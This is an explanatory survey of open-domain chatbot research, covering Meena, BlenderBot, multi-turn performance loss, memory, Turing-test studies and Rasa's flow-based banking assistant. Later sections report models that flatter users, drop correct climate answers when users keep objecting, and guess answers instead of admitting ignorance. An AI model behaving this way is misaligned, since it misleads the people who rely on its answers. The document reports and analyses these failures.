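To test Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues asked people to chat with it about anything for 14 to 28 turns and judge whether each reply was *sensible*, meaning completely reasonable in context. A reply that contradicted an earlier turn did not count as sensible. People also judged whether each sensible reply was *specific* to the context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a reply about Roger Federer can be both.

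The final score is the average of the two percentages. To show why both were necessary, the researchers tested a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of short conversations, judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, for a score of 35%.

| Chatbot | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 97% | 75% | 86% |
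| Meena, full version | – | – | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | – | – | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Mitsuku was a rule-based chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times. The neural papers of 2015 had not compared their networks with hand-written rules, so Meena's large lead over Mitsuku was important new evidence. But DialoGPT, also a large transformer trained on conversation, lost to both Mitsuku and Cleverbot. Google had to write its own program for choosing DialoGPT's words, which may have lowered DialoGPT's score, but using a neural network evidently did not guarantee better conversation.

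XiaoIce's score is probably too low, because most of Google's volunteers shared one account, which confused XiaoIce's record of the user, and they tested a limited version. Some volunteers also noticed empathy and personality in its replies, which the test did not measure. Even so, the result shows that turns per session is a poor measure of whether a chatbot makes sense.

Meena avoided many generic replies by randomly sampling 20 candidates and using the most probable one. With beam search instead, its top replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" included "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced answers about snorkelling, waves and the smell of the sea.

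About a third of conversations with the basic version of Meena still contained repetition towards the end. In one of the worst, Meena said it would love to go to Japan. The user asked whether it was lying, then said this made them sad, then complained that it was blocking them out. Meena answered each message with almost the same sentence about Japan.

Google added a hand-written rule that rejected any candidate response sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. A better method of sampling words had already raised Meena's score from 72% to 74%, and this rule raised it to 79%. The rule prevented the repetition but did not teach Meena to recognise the user's complaint.

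### Retrieval, generation or both

Facebook's researchers compared the methods more directly in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They trained a retrieval model, a generative model and a *retrieve-and-refine* model, all transformers, on the same conversations. The retrieve-and-refine model found a stored reply and added it to the input of the generator, which could copy parts of it, change it or write something else.

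Generators trained this way tend to ignore the stored reply because it often has little to do with the reply they are learning to predict. The researchers therefore sometimes replaced the stored reply with the correct one during training, so that the generator learned to use the reply it was given.

At first, judges preferred the retrieval model. Each model talked to itself, and the judges compared the conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. They chose retrieval over generation by 67% to 33% and over retrieve-and-refine by 60% to 40%, though the second result could have been due to chance.

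Beam search tends to produce short replies, which judges found dull, so the researchers then made the generator produce at least 20 tokens before it could end a reply. In new conversations with people, generation beat retrieval by 71% to 29%, and retrieve-and-refine beat retrieval by 70% to 30%. Without the minimum length, retrieve-and-refine was significantly better than plain generation, but with it the difference was not significant.

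Retrieval had also beaten generation on Persona-Chat two years earlier. BlenderBot's results suggest that part of retrieval's advantage there may have come from the method used to select the generative models' words, rather than from what the models had learned. The change from self-chat to conversations with people could also have affected the comparison between retrieval and generation.

The best version of BlenderBot was a plain generative model with 2.7 billion parameters. Judges preferred it to Meena by 75% to 25%, but without the minimum reply length, the same model only tied with Meena. A larger version had lower perplexity but did slightly worse on engagement, so the strong correlation Google had found between perplexity and quality did not always hold.

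Judges also rated BlenderBot nearly as highly as people, preferring its conversations to those between Google employees 49% of the time. Its developers warned against concluding that they had nearly solved open-domain conversation.

### What fourteen turns could hide

The judges answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" after reading conversations that typically had about 14 turns. The conversations began with "Hi!" and usually stayed on topics such as pets and hobbies. The researchers also collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and found no significant drop in the second half. They thought detecting a drop might require longer conversations, or judges who read each one in full.

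BlenderBot's replies averaged 21 tokens and its partners' messages 16, so its 128-token context held about seven turns. By the end of a 14-turn conversation, the first half no longer fit. This mattered little in a chat between strangers, who seldom need to return to an earlier point.

The chatbot repeated some phrases so often that it would have annoyed regular users. It used "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in a similar amount of human conversation. Additional training to discourage common phrases reduced this to 60, but judges did not find the retrained chatbot more engaging. They saw each conversation separately, so they had little chance to notice the repetition.

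BlenderBot sometimes contradicted itself or asked what pets a user had after the user had mentioned a dog. It could ask this even when the mention of the dog was still in its context. The researchers thought the model had failed to infer that the question was unnecessary, so a longer context would not necessarily have prevented the error.

*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) gives an example of BlenderBot mishandling a correction. A tester offers to teach it to make lentil soup and begins by telling it to take two cups of lentils. BlenderBot replies that it has never had lentil soup, then asks whether the tester has a favourite recipe to share. The tester points out that they have already told it. BlenderBot apologises for missing this and asks for their favourite soup recipe again.

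The tester makes two more attempts to get back to the recipe. BlenderBot accepts the offer, then asks about other recipes, and finally says it does not want the soup recipe. The first step came only four turns before the tester's first complaint, so it should still have been within BlenderBot's context. BlenderBot had learned to apologise when someone objected, but the apology did not change what it did next.

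### Remembering the previous conversation

BlenderBot also remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Xu and colleagues created a dataset, Multi-Session Chat, to train and test chatbots on remembering earlier conversations. Pairs of paid workers played characters who met for up to five sessions of at most 14 turns each. The first session came from Persona-Chat. Before each later session, the researchers told the workers to pretend that between an hour and a week had passed.

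Because different workers could play the same character in different sessions, other workers summarised the important facts after each session for the next pair to read. The five-session conversations averaged about 66 turns, several times as many as in the usual datasets.

Access to earlier sessions helped a network most at the start of a new one. Including the text of the first session lowered its perplexity from 9.46 to 9.18 over the whole second session. For the opening message alone, perplexity fell from 9.96 to 7.55, and to 6.98 with a human-written summary. People often begin by asking about something they discussed last time, then move on to talk that depends much less on the past.

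Xu and colleagues tried three ways to give a chatbot this information:

- **A longer context.** They extended BlenderBot's limit from 128 to 1,024 tokens. Even this often could not hold all the earlier sessions.
- **Retrieval from past sessions.** The chatbot stored the old conversations, searched them for relevant parts and gave these to the generator.
- **Summaries.** After each turn, a second network either wrote a sentence about what was new or decided that nothing needed saving. The chatbot could then search these sentences instead of the full conversations.

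The second and third methods retrieved information for the generator to use in its reply, whereas Cleverbot had retrieved the reply itself.

For the human test, workers read a summary of four sessions and then played one of the characters in the fifth. They marked whether each chatbot reply was engaging and whether it referred to topics from earlier sessions, then rated the chatbot out of 5.

| Chatbot | Replies that used the partner's earlier topics | Engaging replies | Final rating |
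|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 14.5% | 53.0% | 3.14 |
| New training, 128 tokens | 21.8% | 56.5% | 3.29 |
| New training, 1,024 tokens | 22.5% | 54.2% | 3.47 |
| New training, searchable summaries | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.65 |

Training on the new conversations helped even with the old context limit. Making the context eight times as long barely changed how often the chatbot used its partner's earlier topics, but adding searchable summaries made a large difference. Two other versions with summaries got similar final ratings and used those earlier topics in 26.4% and 30.7% of replies. The chatbot apparently benefited more from getting the relevant facts than from getting more of the conversation.

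Researchers still use Multi-Session Chat to test memory, for example in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026). But the 2021 experiment did not test whether a chatbot could update what it remembered. Its summary method added new sentences to the memory and had no separate step for removing old ones. If a user said in the first session that she was a nurse and in the third that she had quit, the memory could contain both facts, and a search might return only the first. A reply asking how things were at the hospital would still count as using one of her earlier topics.

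## Long conversations and corrections with large language models, 2022–2026

Unlike BlenderBot, large language models are also trained to do what users ask. A network that has only learned to predict text might respond to a question with another question, as if continuing an exam paper. In *instruction training*, developers show the network many requests with good replies, then use people's ratings to make the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made chatbots of this kind famous.

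Developers also made the models' context windows much longer. BlenderBot could read 128 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million in February 2024, and by March 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI did too, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). A million tokens can hold about 54,000 turns as short as those in BlenderBot's test conversations.

However, a model can make poor use of text that fits in its context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. The problem is older than long contexts. In 2019, Sankar and colleagues found that small networks hardly used the first turn of a short conversation.

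### ELIZA as a baseline for the Turing test

Large language models have made the most obvious progress in short, open conversation, though not immediately. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public test in which judges mistook ELIZA for a person 22% of the time. The rate for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was only 20% with its best instructions, while GPT-4's ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions.

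In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge talk for five minutes with either a person or a program. The judges judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and the real people 67%.

In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games in all. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the program half the time.

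Some of the models had instructions to play a *persona*, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human:

| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
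| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was human more often than the real people did. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were paying attention and could usually recognise a poor imitation.

A program can lose a Turing test by knowing too much, so GPT-4o's score doesn't mean that it conversed as badly as ELIZA. Some judges correctly identified the person because that person "didn't know something that any AI should know". The persona probably helped with this problem, much as PARRY's suspicious character had excused its odd replies.

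These games had a median length of 8 messages over 4.2 minutes. Weizenbaum's published ELIZA conversation was longer, with 15 messages from the user alone. In 61% of the games, judges made small talk, such as asking about the other party's day or job, which seldom requires remembering earlier turns. The test is good evidence that language models can hold a short conversation on any topic, but it could not show whether they would lose track of what had been said in a long one.

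### A request in five pieces

People often start with a vague request and fill in the details over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when this happens. They split complete requests from standard tests into pieces, which they called *shards*.

In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long he will need to make 60. When the problem is split across several turns, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later turns add that the fight is with his sister, then give his building rate, his target and the melting rate. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's output to 12 snowballs an hour.

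GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the whole request and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever piece suited the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test answered correctly or the simulated user had no pieces left to reveal. The model under test could answer at every turn and only its best answer counted, which gave it an advantage over a model with a single attempt.

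The six tasks were to write Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, solutions to school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 requests for each task and ran them ten times on each of 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also gave the models the original request in one message and, as a check, a single message listing all the pieces as bullet points.

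Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, got these scores out of 100:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

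Models did almost as well with the list as with the original requests, so cutting up the requests had not removed information they needed. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered all 15 models' scores on every task they attempted, except for Command-A's score on table captions, which hardly changed (27.7 with the original requests and 27.9 with one piece per turn). The models did not run out of context. Every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most needed fewer than 8,000, according to the 2026 conference version of Laban and colleagues' paper.

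The average loss was 39%. Laban and colleagues calculated it by dividing each model's score on the split requests by its score on the originals, then averaging the results over tasks and models. The 2025 version also gives a loss of 35%, but only in the caption of its opening figure and without defining it. That number may come from a comparison with the single list instead of the original requests, which gives a loss of about 36%. The conference version has 39% in the caption as well, so that is the figure to use.

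Both versions also mention a fall from 90% to 65%. That is a relative loss of only 28%, and it doesn't match their detailed results, in which even Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 78% on the original requests.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lower *aptitude* and higher *unreliability*. A model's aptitude is its 90th-percentile score over ten attempts at a request, and its unreliability is the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

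The split between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it looks, because on four of the tasks an answer is either right or wrong. A model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on that request and an unreliability of 100, so almost any middling success rate appears as unreliability. Still, the result shows that models could often solve a divided request, but did so inconsistently across runs.

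The models' main mistake was to answer too early. They filled the gaps in a request with assumptions, then relied on their earlier answers even after the user had supplied the missing facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected the ones in between. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

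In a separate experiment on 31 of the more complicated requests, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points when the request was complete to 49 when it was split into just two pieces and 71 with eight. But GPT-4o had no such difficulty translating a German document given two sentences per turn. Unlike a new requirement, which can change an entire program, a new sentence leaves the earlier translation correct.

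Repeating the user's information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 with all the pieces in one list and 59.1 with one piece per turn. When the user added a final message that listed everything again and asked for another attempt, GPT-4o scored 76.6. That message contained the same information as the single list, so the remaining gap must come from the earlier conversation, which included GPT-4o's own wrong answers. GPT-4o had trouble setting aside what it had written, which is a different problem from ELIZA's forgetting nearly everything the user typed.

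Laban and colleagues advise users in this situation to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation.

### Users who never object

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put much of the blame on the simulated user. If a model answers "three hours" too early, this user never objects and supplies the next fact. Liu and colleagues argue that the model then treats the lack of objection as agreement with its assumptions. They also defend early answers as reasonable, because training rewards helpfulness and many users would rather have a provisional answer than a series of questions.

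Users who stay silent are somewhat realistic. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research that found a repair about every 1.4 minutes in conversations between people. He also cites other research that found people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were talking to a machine.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second language model, the *mediator*, which rewrites the conversation so far as a single complete request. The answering model then responds to that request. XiaoIce had done something similar on a smaller scale by replacing pronouns in a message with names.

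Another model wrote general rules to guide the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. It needed only five examples per task. One rule was to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the AI's replies.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, and arranged the pieces of each request in a logical order:

| Model | Complete request | One piece per turn | With rewriting |
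|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2's reported average for complete requests is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1. With that correction, rewriting recovered about 60% of the loss for each model.

This is good evidence for rewriting but weak evidence about passive users, because the users in Liu and colleagues' experiment were as passive as before and none objected to wrong answers. The rule about ignoring the AI's replies also supports Laban and colleagues' explanation that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers.

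Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training alone could close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. They cite as evidence that models of all sizes lost a similar share of their performance in the original study. They put that loss at about 60%, which is actually the share the models kept. The larger problem with their argument is that the user has supplied every detail by the final turn of a divided request. The mediator still recovered most of the loss using only the conversation and some general rules.

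*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) provides a better test of the argument because it includes users who object. It introduces a benchmark in which users clarify, reject or revise something during a conversation, and compares the results with matching single-turn requests. Leading models still did worse in conversation, and the loss could persist or deepen as the dialogue continued. User objections evidently don't eliminate the problem, though passive users may make it worse.

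### Teaching a model to wait

If models have the ability to solve divided requests, training might teach them to use it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried this on five small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method has two stages:

1. **Learning to wait.** The model trains on conversations in which the right response to an incomplete request is to hold back or ask for a missing detail. Once the user has supplied everything, the model learns to give a correct answer that it produced itself when it had all the details in one list.
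2. **Learning from itself.** One copy of the model gets the complete list, and another gets the same details over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. An algorithm compares the two copies' probabilities for each word of the final answer, then adjusts the second copy to bring its probabilities closer to those of the first.

The second stage was necessary because the first made models too reluctant to answer. It doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, since the same model already does well when it gets all the details at once.

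On maths problems, the trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance and recovered 75–100% of what they had lost. Their token use also fell by up to a third. They recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands too, after a little further training.

This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone cannot solve the problem, since Chen and colleagues used the same kind of passive user. But waiting is an unusually good strategy in this test, because the missing facts always arrive. A real user may never mention them, or may want a rough answer immediately. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works as well on much larger models.

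### How large the loss is now

The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave Laban and colleagues' study an Outstanding Paper award in April 2026. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues report in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (2026) that the award committee discussed the study's use of dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant.

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the single list, and the original loss on that basis was about 36%.

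Newer models did not always do better. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2's performance fell by 47% when the request came in pieces, compared with 38% for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

That rerun, from February 2026, predates models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the later benchmarks measure something different. In *ToolTurns* (November 2026), a benchmark of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The gap ranged from 2 to 16 points across the models tested. The follow-ups were separate requests that depended on the conversation so far, not pieces of the opening request. The automatic judge also was not given the evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported.

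More turns can also help, because they give a model more chances to succeed. *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents in conversations with simulated users. Of the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra had solved the fewest tasks after three turns but the most after eight, when all four had solved between 76% and 82%. This is a strong result for long working conversations, but the study doesn't compare them with requests that contained all the details from the start.

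The loss is no longer universal, at least when models can look up information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search for documents before they answer. Most still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one did nearly as well as when it received the question in a single message. Some of the others lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns, a problem that more context or better search would not fix.

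The best recent estimate for the original test is a loss of about a third in early 2026. Newer results suggest that some models now do much better, but they don't provide a figure to replace that estimate.

### Keeping the latest version of a fact

A chatbot with a long memory also has to keep that memory up to date. Xu and colleagues' summaries for BlenderBot could keep outdated facts alongside new ones, and large language models can make the same kind of error even when the full conversation is in their context.

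*Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026) is a benchmark that includes conversations in which the user revises a price several times. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the user's requirements well, but after repeated revisions it reported a price that the user had already replaced. The old prices were still in its earlier replies and interfered with the new one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 handled such changes more reliably. On the part of the benchmark that tests this ability, models scored between 19.6% and 90.0%.

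A model can also recall a fact but fail to apply it. In another conversation, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, then recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

Separate memory systems do little to reduce such errors. Liu and colleagues tested Mem0, which stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant. On divided requests, Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6 to 56.5, a plain summary raised it to 54.7, and rewriting the request raised it to 73.9. Searchable summaries had helped BlenderBot much more, but its context could not hold the earlier sessions. GPT-4o-mini already had the whole conversation, and the difficulty was in identifying which parts still applied.

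Researchers also test memory over much longer conversations, with benchmarks such as LoCoMo. Liu and colleagues point out that such tests often assume the user makes each turn clear or gives the full background early. A model can do well on them by finding the right fact, without combining several vague or changing ones.

### "No, the other block"

Few studies have directly tested third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding revealed by the other person's reply. *Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) studied it with a simulated robot that moved unmarked blocks on a table. Online workers told the robot which block to pick up, the robot pointed to one, and the workers corrected it if it had misunderstood.

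The researchers collected 795 of these dialogues. They then gave pictures of the table to language models that could process images and asked them to locate the right block. For a correction, the model also received the original instruction and the robot's wrong choice, because a correction such as "the one to the right" can't be understood without knowing which block the robot had pointed to. Twenty-two people did the same task for comparison.

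| | Correct after an instruction | Correct after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 41% |
| LLaVA 1.5, no extra training | 24% | 13% |
| LLaVA 1.5, trained on both | 22% | 44% |
| Idefics2, no extra training | 18% | 0% |
| Idefics2, trained on both | 30% | 26% |
| Random choice among ten blocks | 10% | 10% |

GPT-4o did far worse than people, but its score was 11 percentage points higher after corrections than after first instructions, compared with 7 points higher for people. Its main difficulty may therefore have been locating blocks in a picture. The two smaller models, LLaVA and Idefics2, did worse after a correction unless they had extra training. LLaVA improved greatly when trained on both first instructions and corrections. Idefics2 did best on corrections, at 58%, when trained only on corrections, but that version did poorly on first instructions.

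These results show that a model can follow instructions and still be unable to use a correction. But the models are now more than two years old, and the results mix language with vision, so we can't infer how often a current model would mishandle "No, I meant from Melbourne" in a text-only conversation.

Users can make this kind of repair only if they notice the misunderstanding. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes a coding session in which he told a model that he would return to a software framework and unify it in the future, but needed to escape from it that day. The model began with "Got it", praised the decision and promised a plan with no later unification. It appeared to agree with him but treated the work he had postponed as work he had rejected.

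Bensen later showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. This evidence is anecdotal, because he chose the example from his own sessions and was the only judge of the answers. Still, the failure is more deceptive than ELIZA's "Please go on", because a confident restatement can replace the user's words with something else, which a vague reply does not do.

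### When the user is wrong

A chatbot should accept a correction such as "No, I meant from Melbourne", because the user is the authority on what they meant. But if a user mistakenly writes "No, the capital is Sydney", it should keep to Canberra as Australia's capital. ELIZA could not tell these messages apart. A language model may have learned that Canberra is the capital, but its training to please users can make it agree too readily.

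For a November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London, researchers tested 15 models on climate questions. Once a model had answered correctly, they repeatedly disagreed with it. Every model eventually adopted some of the user's wrong claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). University of Arizona News, in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, reports similar behaviour in seven models and describes it as a weakness that a single exchange might not reveal.

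A model can start with the right fact and abandon it after a user repeatedly objects. A longer conversation is a disadvantage here, even if the model remembers all of it, because each objection repeats the wrong claim in the context, and this repetition may lead the model to change its answer. Invented facts are a separate problem that can appear in a single turn, and they are one reason some organisations still prefer hand-written replies.

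Training a model to resist such pressure could also make it resist genuine corrections. A chatbot could get full marks on a test of genuine corrections by always giving way, or on a test of false ones by never giving way. The block test contained only genuine corrections, and the climate test put pressure only on answers that were already right, so neither test can show whether a model can tell the difference. Researchers would need to mix the two kinds in the same conversations and score them together.

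## Why businesses and clinics still use rules and retrieval, 2022–2026

An invented fact does more harm at a bank or a clinic than in a chat about films, because people act on the answer. A program with hand-written replies takes the same steps every time and uses only approved wording, so it can't make up a refund policy. It may keep quoting a policy the company has dropped, but someone can find the faulty sentence and fix it for every user at once.

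### How often models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often language models make up an answer instead of saying that they don't know. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000.

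The main measure of guessing is what the firm calls the *hallucination rate*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as follows:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers. If a model fails to answer 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 of them, its rate is 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports this rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table also includes figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the test's page. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

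| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so they are much higher than the share of all questions it answers wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

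A low rate doesn't prove knowledge either, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. ELIZA's reply "I am not sure I understand you fully" would also score very well. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the older questions was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing partly on other tests, which reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones, giving developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. When the firm launched its own test in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 4.8. A score of 67 a year later, on harder questions, is a large improvement. It came mostly from greater knowledge, though, and several of the best models still guess at least half the time when they lack the answer.

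The test asks separate questions and measures recall, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles long conversations. It also leaves out the kind of fact a business most needs its chatbot to get right. A model is very unlikely to have learned one bank's current fee for replacing a card, and unless the bank supplies it, the model can only decline to answer or guess.

### Commands from the model, steps from the developer

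Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, found a way to use a language model without giving it control over what the chatbot does. In Rasa's older design, a program sorted each message into one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as "book a taxi". Large companies ended up with hundreds of intents that were hard to tell apart. For example, "I lost my wallet" might call for blocking a card or replacing it. The program also usually sorted each message without using the surrounding conversation.

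*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement. A developer writes a *flow* for each task, which lists the information to collect and the actions to take. The language model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into a few short commands, such as "start this flow" or "set this slot to this value". An ordinary program, the *dialogue manager*, carries them out. Because the model has the whole conversation, it can interpret replies that no keyword list would cover. For example, when the chatbot asks whether the user is travelling in economy class and the user types "sadly", the model issues a command to set the economy slot to true.

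Their longer example of a flow is for transferring money. It collects a recipient and an amount, checks the balance, asks the user to confirm, and sends the payment. Suppose a user types "Transfer 50 euros to Robert":

1. The language model outputs three commands: start the transfer flow, set the recipient to Robert, and set the amount to 50.
2. The dialogue manager starts the flow. Both slots are full, so it skips those questions, checks the balance and asks the user to confirm a transfer of 50 euros to Robert.
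3. The user types "No, 40". The model should output one command, which sets the amount to 40.
4. This triggers a *repair pattern*, a ready-made flow for corrections. The dialogue manager replaces 50 with 40, tells the user, and asks for confirmation again.
5. The user types "Yes", and the dialogue manager sends 40 euros.

The third step is the risky one because the chatbot has just asked a yes-or-no question, and the flow cancels the transfer if the answer is no. If the model processed only the word "No", it would discard the whole request, as TOOT did with its users' train journeys. It can use the context to interpret "No, 40" as a change to the amount and keep Robert as the recipient.

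The confirmation step matters as much as the model. Bocklisch and colleagues also show a minimal flow, which collects the recipient and the amount and then sends the money at once. With that flow, the chatbot would send 50 euros before the user could type "No, 40", and changing a slot doesn't reverse a payment. The user can correct the chatbot because a developer added a confirmation step. TOOT's strictest version, which users rated highest, also confirmed every answer.

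Other patterns deal with interruptions and cancellations. If the user types "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?", the model outputs one command to change the amount and another to start the balance flow. The dialogue manager keeps unfinished flows in a stack, so it puts the balance flow on top, finishes it, and returns to the transfer. If the user wants to drop the transfer, a cancel command triggers the cancellation pattern.

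Rasa wrote these patterns once, and they work with every flow, so developers don't have to write the many separate rules that A.L.I.C.E. would have needed. They write only the normal steps of the task, and can replace any standard pattern that doesn't suit it.

The design also avoids the main mistake language models make when a request arrives in pieces, which is answering too early. The transfer can't go ahead while a slot is empty, however confident the model is. The model also can't delete a flow or rewrite its steps, so a user can't get it to remove the balance check. It can still put a wrong value in a slot. The written steps guarantee that the chatbot will ask before it pays, but the user has to notice if the amount is wrong.

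### Rasa's own test

Bocklisch and colleagues built two versions of an assistant for an imaginary travel rewards bank account, one with the new design and one with the old. They ran both through 71 scripted conversations of 2 to 19 turns, using GPT-4 as the language model.

| | New design | Intent-based design |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations passed | 68 of 71 | 34 of 71 |
| Lines of code and data | 1,169 | 1,713 |

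The gap is large, but the company was comparing its new product with its old one, and the developers used the 71 conversations as a guide while building both assistants. Each conversation tested a different course of events, such as a correction or a change of task, and none tested different wordings of the same request. The result is good evidence that the older design needs far more work to cover such conversations, but it doesn't show how often real customers would get what they wanted. Bocklisch and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the numbers.

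They attribute the new design's success with corrections to the simpler task it gives the language model. Earlier research had found language models poor at conversational repair, but in those tests the models had to write free-form answers that drew on their own knowledge. In Rasa's design, the model only has to choose a command, and the new value usually appears word for word in the conversation. As in older booking systems, a short list of slots covers everything the user could be correcting.

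That list also limits what the user can ask for. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) gives the example "Transfer 40 euros to each David and Sarah". Most banking apps have no screen for this, because single transfers make up over 95% of daily use and an extra option would complicate them. A written flow with one slot for the recipient can't handle the request either. Even if the language model interprets it correctly, someone still has to write a flow that pays two people or make the existing one run twice.

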